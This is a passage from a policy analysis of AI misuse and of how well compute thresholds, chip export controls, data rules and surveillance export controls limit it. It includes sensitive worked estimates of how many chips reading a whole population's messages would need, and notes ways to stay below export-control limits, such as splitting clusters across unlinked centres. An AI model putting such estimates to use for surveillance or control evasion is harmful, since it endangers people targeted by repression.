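Personal data might help with that in a way these experiments could not detect. They measured how well a message works on people whom the researchers had already recruited, while a campaign also has to decide whom to approach. Suppose it can hold 100,000 conversations, that 10% of voters are undecided, and that a conversation wins over 4% of undecided voters and nobody else:

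votes gained = conversations × share who are undecided × share of those won over

100,000 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 400

A model that is 51% more persuasive would gain about 600 votes. Using the old model with a list on which half the people really are undecided would gain 2,000. On these made-up numbers, population data helps far more with choosing an audience than Hackenburg and colleagues found it helps with tailoring a message. But AI has made conversations very cheap, and a campaign doesn't need the list if it can afford to approach everybody.

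### How the three harms compare

| Harm | Scarcest input | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Model capability against well-secured targets; attackers' time against careless ones | Tests by AISI and Carlini and colleagues of different models on the same targets | High for test networks, moderate for real ones, which may have staff watching for intruders |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory skill and materials for novices; possibly specialised training data for experts | Active Site's trial for novices; O'Brien and colleagues on what a model loses without the data | Low, because the trial used older models and there is little public evidence on experts |
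| Persuasion | Probably people's attention, then the model's training and instructions | The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which did not test attention | Moderate to high that tailoring adds little; low on the importance of attention and of data for choosing an audience |

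## What can limits on computing power do about these harms?

Governments have tried to limit dangerous AI mostly by limiting compute. Compute thresholds place legal duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Export controls keep the most powerful chips away from certain countries. Both target model capability, so they should help most with harms that require highly capable models, such as cyberattacks on well-defended networks, and least with surveillance that runs on simple rules.

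### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute. It gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms.

Computing power is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with cooling to match. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are. Few companies supply it, and one manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

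Published data has almost none of these properties. Anybody can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Algorithms are also hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict an encryption method called RSA. But this argument is weaker for operational data, such as a tax authority's files, which are not on the open web. The IRS was able to refuse two of ICE's requests for addresses.

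Sastry and colleagues limit their argument to frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, which need enormous amounts of compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, mainly because developers bought more chips. Whoever controls large clusters can therefore influence who can build such models. The researchers concede that small-scale uses, "like specialized AI applied to military use", probably need other rules, and they recommend leaving small amounts of compute unregulated.

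Outsiders can learn little about what even a large data centre is doing. A satellite can photograph the building, but only the operator can find out whether the chips inside are being used to recommend videos or to read citizens' messages. Requiring operators to check and report this would itself raise privacy concerns. Microsoft's privacy rules, for example, stopped it from looking at what Unit 8200 stored.

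### Thresholds for training

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama-3-70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Two thresholds have mattered most. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California has since put the same threshold into state law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

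Gupta and colleagues list estimates for models available in 2024, including 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.5. Both were above the European threshold, but none of the listed models reached the American one, which Gupta and colleagues call arbitrary.

Llama-3-70B was below both thresholds but could already summarize messages and extract addresses from documents. A newer model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to cross even the European threshold. The rules that Xinjiang's platform used to flag people needed no training. A threshold also places duties on the developer, but a police force can download a finished model and run it.

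### US chip controls from 2022 to now

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips above certain levels of processing power and chip-to-chip communication speed. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a slightly modified version of its H100 chip. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply restricted chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement remains fully in force.

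In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The controls on China then loosened. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Baker McKenzie says that since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must show that the US has enough of the chips and that an American laboratory has tested them. Morgan Lewis (2026) adds that the Chinese importer must screen its own customers, including those who would use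 the chips remotely. American officials therefore depend on the importer to notice if one of its customers works for the security services.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A company in Shanghai could therefore legally run its models on restricted chips in Malaysia.

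A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

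A chip's score in this unit is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit equals about 760 of these chips.

Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Chinese companies can therefore still rent chips abroad to process records of what hundreds of millions of people watch and buy, if they use the results for recommendations.

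### The Berkeley critique

Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure. In the first, Gupta and colleagues say that a small model with the right data can match a large one, so regulators should assess models and data together. In the second, Gupta and Reddie use "LLM Mirage" to mean the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it.

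Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the US government never defined which uses of AI its thresholds were meant to prevent, it could change the thresholds without evidence about those uses. The Commerce Department justified dropping the AI Diffusion Rule by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. The H200 decision likewise became a negotiation over revenue and competitiveness. Gupta and Reddie add that this focus overlooks surveillance tools that don't use language models, which suppliers already export to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

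They would define weaponization by what people intend to do with a system and what it can demonstrably do. An independent body would test models on dangerous tasks, such as writing exploits or recognizing military targets in poor images. If mid-range chips turned out to be enough for one of these tasks, the government would tighten its export thresholds. The tests would give officials better evidence but would not stop them from trading controls away for other reasons.

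The technical evidence is less convincing. The most striking comparison in Gupta and colleagues uses RefCOCO, a test that gives a model a phrase describing an object in a picture and has it outline that object. The score is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 90, the score is 90/110, or about 82%. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7%, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4%.

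This proves that a larger model is not always better, but not that data made the difference. UniLSeg is built for outlining objects and PaliGemma is a general model for images and text, so they differ in design as well as data. A fair test would be to train one design on several datasets, and then train several sizes of that design on the same dataset.

Another of their examples comes closer to this. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was much worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at answering questions, but overtook it after further training on how to use retrieved documents. The small model's size stayed the same, so its improvement must have come from the extra training. The comparison doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 would have done with the same training.

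Gupta and colleagues also point out that methods become more efficient, so a fixed threshold covers less over time. In under a year, researchers raised the accuracy of one type of image classifier from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting its computation by 42%, from 17.6 billion operations to 10.2 billion. The general point is sound, although these figures count the operations needed to process one image, whereas legal thresholds count all the operations used in training. Developers with the largest clusters can also use more efficient methods to build even stronger models.

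Their broadest claim is that the limit shifts from size to data as a model grows. A small model must first learn the form of its task, such as grammar, and at that stage added size helps most. Once the model is fluent, they suggest, it becomes "data-bound", and better data improves its answers more than added size would. They present this as a hypothesis, and none of their comparisons varies size and data separately. The cyber tests described earlier fit the hypothesis poorly, because stronger models kept doing much better on the same targets, though better training data may have been part of the reason.

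Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the export rules. The controls failed to keep such models out of China, but they also let companies buy Nvidia's H800 for seven months, so they are a poor test of what stricter controls would do.

### How many chips would it take to read everyone's messages?

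Surveillance with language models needs compute mainly to run the model. Running one takes about two operations per token for each active parameter. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token.) The number of chips needed is therefore:

chips = people × tokens per person per day × 2 × active parameters / (86,400 × useful operations per second)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose a government wants to read the messages of a billion people, who each write 1,000 tokens a day, or about 750 words of English. It uses a model with 30 billion active parameters:

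10⁹ × 10³ × 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10²² operations a day

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, the government needs roughly 1,700 chips.

It might want much more than that. Processing 100,000 tokens per person would take 100 times as many chips, and would let the model read each day's messages together with those of the previous three months, or a transcript of about eight hours of speech.

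| Task | People | Tokens per person per day | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the day's messages | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Read messages with three months of history | 1 billion | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| Read messages and history with a model a tenth of the size, then pass 1% to the full model | 1 billion | 100,000 | 19,000 |
| Read messages and history for a group the size of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslim population | 13 million | 100,000 | 2,300 |

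These figures are rough. Very long texts and speech recognition take more computation than the formula allows for, but a program can reuse some of its work from one day to the next. Chips a third as fast would triple every figure.

The first task is too small for chip controls to prevent. At the server power that Sastry and colleagues cite, 1,700 H100s would draw about 2.2 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres. The work is also easy to divide, because the model can read each person's messages separately. Slow connections between chips would therefore hardly matter, though they seriously hinder the training of a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

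Under the November rule, 1,700 H100s in one foreign data centre would exceed the limit of about 760. A customer could stay below the limit by splitting the chips among three unlinked centres. But police are unlikely to send a whole population's messages abroad when they could buy the chips and keep the messages at home.

The second task is much easier to obstruct. It would draw about 220 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts in 2023. A government could use far fewer chips with the two-stage version, but the small model would miss some of what the large one would have caught.

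A government could read the messages and history of a persecuted minority of 13 million people with only slightly more chips than it would need to skim a billion people's daily messages. Chip controls therefore offer the least protection to the people a government is most likely to watch closely.

After the model has done the reading, officials would also have to check the people it flagged. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, they would have a million false alarms to check. If each official could check five a day, this would take 200,000 officials, as many as Xinjiang's authorities sent to visit homes. A government that wanted fewer false alarms might spend more computation on each person, so limits on chips could keep its surveillance less accurate. But Xinjiang showed that less accurate surveillance does not necessarily protect the people it flags.

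### Could a police force get the chips?

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records and found that the Chinese military kept acquiring restricted chips, including the H100, for years after the controls began. It acquired them through a network of 374 companies and institutions. In 2024, C4ADS had already identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted chips.

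Researchers can document only small quantities of chips. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the same price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments would supply less than a third of the chips needed for the first reading task.

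AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The true total is certainly higher, because smugglers try not to leave records. If the chips in that 1.5 gigawatts drew as much power as H100s, there would be over a million of them. Reading a billion people's daily messages would take about 0.15% of those chips, and reading three months of history as well would take about 15%. The Chinese government could find the first amount without anybody noticing, but the second would take a large number of chips away from China's AI companies.

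At $30,000 a chip, the first task would cost about $51 million and the second over $5 billion. Yinchuan's police platform cost nearly $43 million for a single city, not much less than the first task.

China also makes its own chips. SemiAnalysis has forecast that Huawei could produce millions of them in a year before a shortage of advanced memory held it back. Some of the components came from abroad. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports the argument that controls may push China to develop its own industry faster, but notes that self-reliance was already Chinese policy.

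### Have the controls slowed Chinese surveillance firms?

The US first restricted American companies from supplying these firms in October 2019, when BIS put 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang (CSIS, *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*). The 28 included the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

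The restrictions had a limited immediate effect. Hikvision said it had expected them and stockpiled key parts, and TechCentral reported that most of Hikvision's American suppliers were still doing business with it within the rules. In 2023, SenseTime came first in NIST's test on webcam pictures. Nobody knows how well it would have done without the restrictions, but they did not stop it from making leading software.

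An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the flow of American technology to Chinese police slowed considerably after 2019, but by then the technology had provided a foundation for the surveillance system. Chinese companies have since built on that technology and replaced some of it. Restrictions on new sales could not remove what police had already installed.

The best evidence that chip controls slowed a surveillance project concerns Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet censorship system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2026) analyses the company's leaked files. According to LatestLY's summary of the findings, Geedge tried to predict people's behaviour by connecting their movements with what they did online, including the films they watched and the books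 they read. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the company struggled to develop this technology while US restrictions were in place.

If a lack of chips was the reason, this is a case against the marginal claim, because Geedge had large stores of data and could not make full use of them. But the timing alone does not prove that it was, and LatestLY says only that the restrictions "may have" slowed the company. Predicting dissent is also difficult because few people become dissidents, so a model has few examples to learn from, and more chips would not supply any. One company's troubles are also weak evidence about whether a lack of chips would hinder police who only want to find people who have already done something. The school in Xinjiang that tracks its students' meals and movements uses chips too weak for the export controls to cover.

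### Were the controls meant for these harms?

Defenders of compute controls can reply that the controls were never meant to address surveillance or small drones. Gupta and Reddie themselves note that Biden's executive order justified its threshold by the risk that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues excluded small military systems from the start. Showing that a cheap model can guide a drone therefore does not show that compute controls fail at their intended purpose.

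That is a good defence of the training thresholds, but it works less well for the chip controls. Their declared purpose in 2022 was to slow China's military modernization, which includes targeting. Some supporters also expect them to limit surveillance. C4ADS says the controls are meant to curb China's access to technology that enables "mass surveillance campaigns".

Compute controls can help most against cyberattacks, where a stronger model makes the most difference. If a shortage of chips delayed a hostile state's models by a year, companies would have another year to fix flaws that the leading models had found. The delay would help less if the state could steal a leading model's weights or use the model through a reseller. Gupta and Reddie, who do not claim that compute is irrelevant, want governments to set thresholds according to what tests show a given amount of hardware can do.

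For reading messages, a threshold set that way would have to be low enough to cover clusters of one or two thousand chips, which many ordinary companies use. Operators would also have to report what each customer was doing with the chips. Sastry and colleagues advise against regulating small amounts of compute, partly because of the risk to privacy.

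## Can data and surveillance equipment be controlled instead?

A police force that can process a billion people's messages with fewer than 2,000 chips still has to obtain the messages. Regulators could therefore restrict existing records, the cameras and phone taps that produce new ones, and the connections between databases, rather than chips.

### Which layer is easiest to govern?

Data has few of the properties that make chips easy to regulate. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) concedes this, though it argues that governments should control data. One developer can use a dataset without making it less useful to others. Data also fits on a hard drive, so someone can move it without the power supply and cooling that reveal a large cluster of chips.

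A leak is permanent because copies of the data survive. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register and destroyed perhaps 15% of the cards, but the Germans already had a copy of the index of Jews.

However, many records lose value with time. If a tenth of the population moves house every year, the share of addresses still correct after t years is about 0.9^t, or 73% after three years and 48% after seven. A phone's location can be out of date within minutes. A regulator who cannot recall an old file can still stop the next update. Stopping updates doesn't help with birth dates or fingerprints, which stay the same, or much with faces, since good software can match pictures taken 12 years apart.

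Sensors, like chips, are physical. A street camera needs power, a network connection and repairs, and passers-by can usually see it. But cameras are cheap, companies in many countries sell them, and shops and railways have ordinary reasons to own them.

Joining a database to someone else's usually requires the other holder's cooperation, both to set up the connection and to maintain it, so people have several chances to refuse. It also tends to leave a contract or other agreement that a court can examine.

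| Layer | What helps a regulator | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The holder can refuse to release it | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Fresh data | The supplier has to keep delivering it | Agencies can often switch to another source |
| Sensors | They are physical and need upkeep | They are cheap and have many legitimate uses |
| Joined databases | Two organizations must cooperate, usually on paper | A government can order its own departments to cooperate |

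Where courts are independent, the joining of databases looks easiest to govern, followed by fresh data, which often arrives through the same connections. A court has to act before the records are transferred, because the agency that receives them can pass them on, as ICE passed Medicaid data to Palantir. Where courts do what the government wants, domestic law protects none of the four layers, and outsiders can affect only what crosses the border, which is mostly equipment and software.

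### Limits on collection and sharing

Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data and to state their purpose. They may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, which makes it harder to join databases. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

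The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied records from a company that followed visitors across travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company saw 12.5% fewer people, though it could follow the rest for longer. The GDPR has done less to restrain Clearview AI, whose database of faces kept growing after European regulators fined the company.

Since February 2025, a narrower rule in the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Restricting the databases is sensible because a company can replace its matching software much more easily than its database. But Clearview had already built most of its database by then, and the ban does not cover databases that governments make from passport and driving licence photographs.

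In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. One exception covers any "routine use" compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the data, and the agency itself announces its routine uses. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people ICE wants to deport cannot rely on it. The orders that stopped the IRS from sharing addresses relied heavily on the tax code, which has much stricter rules.

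Privacy Act rulings have not always stood either. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland cited the act when she restricted access to Social Security records by the Department of Government Efficiency, a team President Trump created to cut federal spending. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have concluded that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar data from a broker. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Tell Congress* that police who do so bypass the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

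Many members of Congress agree. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and it died in the Senate. Montana passed a similar law in 2025, but it binds only state and local agencies. More recently, Representative Keith Self introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from obtaining surveillance camera data without a warrant, according to *Congressmen Want to Force Feds to Get Warrant* (Tennant, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine.

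Requiring a warrant to buy data would work best for phone locations, because an agency that lost its subscription would soon have no current data. It would have less effect on addresses, because ICE could lose its LexisNexis records and still use Medicaid's, which the government did not buy. A rule that covered only purchases might therefore lead agencies to rely more on each other's files, so Congress would need to tighten the Privacy Act as well.

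### Keeping Americans' data from foreign governments

The US government has moved faster to stop foreign governments from buying Americans' data than to stop its own agencies. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars American companies from selling bulk sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to buyers with close ties to them. The size at which data counts as "bulk" depends on its type:

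| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a phone's advertising code | 100,000 people |

The limits apply even if the seller has removed the names. That is sensible, because de Montjoye and colleagues easily singled out phone users from location data alone. A separate 2024 law bans data brokers from sending even one American's sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

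Controls on data will be harder to enforce than controls on chips. A company may still sell data to a buyer in another country if the contract forbids resale to the six governments. Customs officers can sometimes find smuggled chips, but a buyer who resells a file ships nothing they could inspect. Foreign governments can also steal data. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

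Khlaaf and colleagues also pointed out that the executive order behind the rule restricted transfers of data but not of AI models, which can leak their training data. The final rule partly closes this gap. In one of its examples, a company that licenses a chatbot to a restricted buyer counts as selling data if it should know that the chatbot can reproduce sensitive records from its training data. The rule would probably still allow transfers of a model that has only learned a skill, such as understanding a dialect, from people's data.

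Khlaaf and colleagues go further and suggest extending US arms-export law, which already covers some technical data, to data for AI systems that support military intelligence, surveillance and command. But ordinary advertising data can serve these purposes too, so a strict rule would apply to much of the internet economy.

### Fifteen ways to govern training data

Hausenloy and colleagues focus mainly on the training data of the most advanced models. They argue that developers need more data roughly in proportion to the compute they use, and cite estimates that suitable public data could run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then depend more on data vendors, which governments can regulate.

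Hausenloy and colleagues describe 15 mechanisms, though they give the number as 16 in their introduction. Ten have already been used or researched to some extent. Developers can limit who fine-tunes a model (trains it further), screen its inputs and outputs, watermark what it produces, check the documents it retrieves, and give beneficial material more weight in training. Governments can license access to dangerous datasets, make web scrapers record their sources, extend privacy law to synthetic and inferred data, and require developers to prove what they trained on. Volunteers can label data as safe or unsafe.

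The other five are the paper's own recommendations:

| Mechanism | How it would work | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Publishers put a registered random string in dangerous documents, and developers must discard any document that contains it | A hostile developer can delete the string and keep the document |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers remove harmful material before training | The finished model may be able to look the material up |
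| Mandatory reporting | Large developers and data vendors show their datasets to an auditor | The auditor needs experts who can assess enormous datasets |
| Dataset security | Developers guard datasets as closely as they guard model weights | Attackers can extract some training data from the model itself |
| Know-your-customer checks | Vendors verify who is buying large or sensitive datasets | A developer that generates synthetic data needs no vendor |

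The paper proposes introducing canary tokens first, to find out how much unauthorized use there is. Reporting and customer checks would follow, then filtering and security rules if they proved necessary.

Governments have adopted only small parts of this. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which shows far less than an auditor would see. The paper cites California's SB 1047 as a precedent for several of its ideas, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

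Synthetic data is the most serious threat to this approach. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may be able to generate dangerous training data before its developer has added any safeguards. One unregulated model could then supply material that every regulated developer had filtered out.

These mechanisms suit biological weapons better than surveillance. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering removed dangerous biological knowledge from small language models. But neither filtering nor compute thresholds affect officials who flag people with simple rules, or police who run a downloaded model on their own registers. Input screening and checks on retrieved documents do cover what a finished model reads, but they are meant to stop people from attacking or manipulating the model. If governments extended customer checks to brokers of personal data, the checks might expose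 a foreign intelligence service buying through a shell company, but they would not hinder ICE, which buys under its own name.

### Export controls on surveillance goods

Governments can also try to keep surveillance equipment and software from those who would misuse them.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Exports of American goods and technology to named organizations | Has covered Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance firms since October 2019 |
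| EU dual-use regulation | Exports of items designed for covert surveillance, where there is a risk of repression | In force in its current form since September 2021 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | A shared list that includes phone interception equipment and systems for monitoring internet traffic | 42 countries take part, each applying the list through its own law |
| China's draft catalogue | Exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI | Published for comment in October 2026 |

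The Entity List can also cover foreign-made products, generally if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of their value. But it limits what the listed companies can buy, and they can still sell their own cameras abroad. Feldstein reported in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) that Hikvision and Dahua, both on the list since 2019, made nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras.

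Under the EU rule, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use the product for repression, and it must tell the authorities if its own checks reveal such a risk. The rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes visible street cameras. According to European Commission guidance from 2024, face recognition software can be covered if it is suited to analysing stored video, but exporters have to assess each product.

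Wassenaar's entry on internet monitoring comes close to describing an integration pipeline. It covers systems that work on a national network, extract and index what people send, search by details such as a name or email address, and map a person's contacts. The control applies only to systems with all these features, so a vendor might avoid it by leaving one out. Ordinary cameras and face recognition software are not on the list. China does not take part, and Russia, which does, can block changes to the list because they require consensus.

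China's draft export controls are mainly meant to protect advanced Chinese technology. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict models with at least two trillion parameters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) says that the proposed restricted list also includes voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices. It adds that technology already public through open source or academic papers is exempt.

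The ban on models trained on sensitive data follows the logic of Khlaaf and colleagues' argument, since it treats the model as a way for data to leave the country. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through programming interfaces. A foreign police force could therefore still use a restricted model that runs on a Chinese company's servers.

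### Who buys surveillance AI?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, China was the seller in 238 of 1,488 deals (16%), the United States in 211 (14%), and 31 other countries in the rest. These sales were far less concentrated than chip production, and a complete ban by either country would have left most of the trade unaffected.

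Buyers also spread their purchases among several suppliers. Feldstein gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which used Huawei for safe cities (urban camera and sensor networks), Google and Microsoft for cloud servers, Britain's BAE for mass surveillance systems and Japan's NEC for face recognition cameras.

Beraja and colleagues then compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and lasers. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after subtracting any such difference in its other advanced exports. For the United States, the result was close to zero. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted their own sales, but China showed a similar, weaker pattern before those restrictions began.

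When unrest rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the country was also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Purchases from the United States and purchases by mature democracies did not follow this pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons did, which suggests that governments bought the weapons and the AI to stay in control.

It is less clear what the buyers gained. Of the 23 autocracies and weak democracies that bought little Chinese AI during unrest, five later became consolidated democracies, compared with one of the 21 that bought more. If the six transitions were distributed at random across the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have one or none about 11% of the time. Democratic institutions also declined more in countries that bought more during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline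 may both result from a government's decision to tighten control.

The study provides little evidence about what buyers already had. Countries without their own AI investment imported more from China, so the deals probably supplied model capability that they lacked. Chinese aid did not predict purchases. Beraja and colleagues did not measure whether buyers had population registers or trained operators, so their study cannot test the marginal claim.

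### Does the equipment work without registers or trained staff?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) describes how Malaysia's police bought face recognition from the Chinese company Yitu and connected their body cameras to a central database. The state was well prepared to use the technology because it already had pictures of nearly all its adults from the photo identity cards it has long issued.

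A buyer with few photographs would gain much less. Suppose that police film a crowd of 10,000 people, and that their software recognizes 80% of the people whose pictures they hold:

people identified = crowd × share with a picture on file × recall

With a national register that covers 90% of people, they identify 7,200. With criminal records that cover 5%, they identify 400.

Feldstein lists several disappointing projects. Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next few years. A smart city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years because of legal and logistical problems. People he spoke to in the Philippines called the country's Chinese systems largely "security theater". He suggests such projects may fail because governments lack capacity or expertise, or because their systems do not work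 together.

That is consistent with the view that data infrastructure is the limit, but the evidence is weak. Punjab has about ten times as many people as Lahore, so a fall in the city's crime might not have shown up in the provincial figures. Crime is also the wrong measure of repression, because a government can fail to reduce burglary and still track a few hundred opposition politicians.

For that, it needs only a few hundred photographs and no register at all. The problem is false alarms:

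false alarms per day = faces seen × people on the watchlist × false match rate

If 8,000 cameras each capture 5,000 faces a day and the watchlist has 500 people, a false match rate of one in a million comparisons produces 20,000 false alarms a day. If each officer can check 200 alarms a day, the police would need 100 officers. A better algorithm with a rate of one in 100 million would produce 200 false alarms a day, which one officer could check. So a country with few trained staff may gain more from a better model than China does, which weakens the marginal claim for small, targeted operations.

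Sellers can also supply the missing skills. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that reported Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?* says new evidence suggests that China trains far more foreign police than previously thought. An export control that stopped the cameras but allowed the training would still let sellers supply part of what buyers need.

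Domestic law can leave an imported system partly unused. Feldstein recounts that Huawei agreed to build a camera network in Belgrade that would cover "every significant street and passageway". But in 2019 Serbia's data protection commissioner rejected the interior ministry's assessment of the system. After public opposition, the ministry then withdrew two draft laws, in 2021 and 2022, that would have authorized biometric surveillance. Serbia had the cameras and could get the software, but for several years it lacked legal permission for biometric surveillance.

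### Why would a government restrain itself?

The obvious objection to such controls is that the state writes the rules and exempts its own agencies. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and a separate law with more exceptions covers the police. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security. In the United States, the Privacy Act lets the CIA and law enforcement agencies exempt many of their files, and the Justice Department's bulk data rule does not cover the government's official business.

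Even an order against a data broker can contain such an exception. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, moved to ban Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel from selling sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. Venntel's customers included federal agencies.

China also has a data protection law. It has applied to both state bodies and companies since November 2021, but officials don't have to tell people that their data is being used if doing so would obstruct official work.

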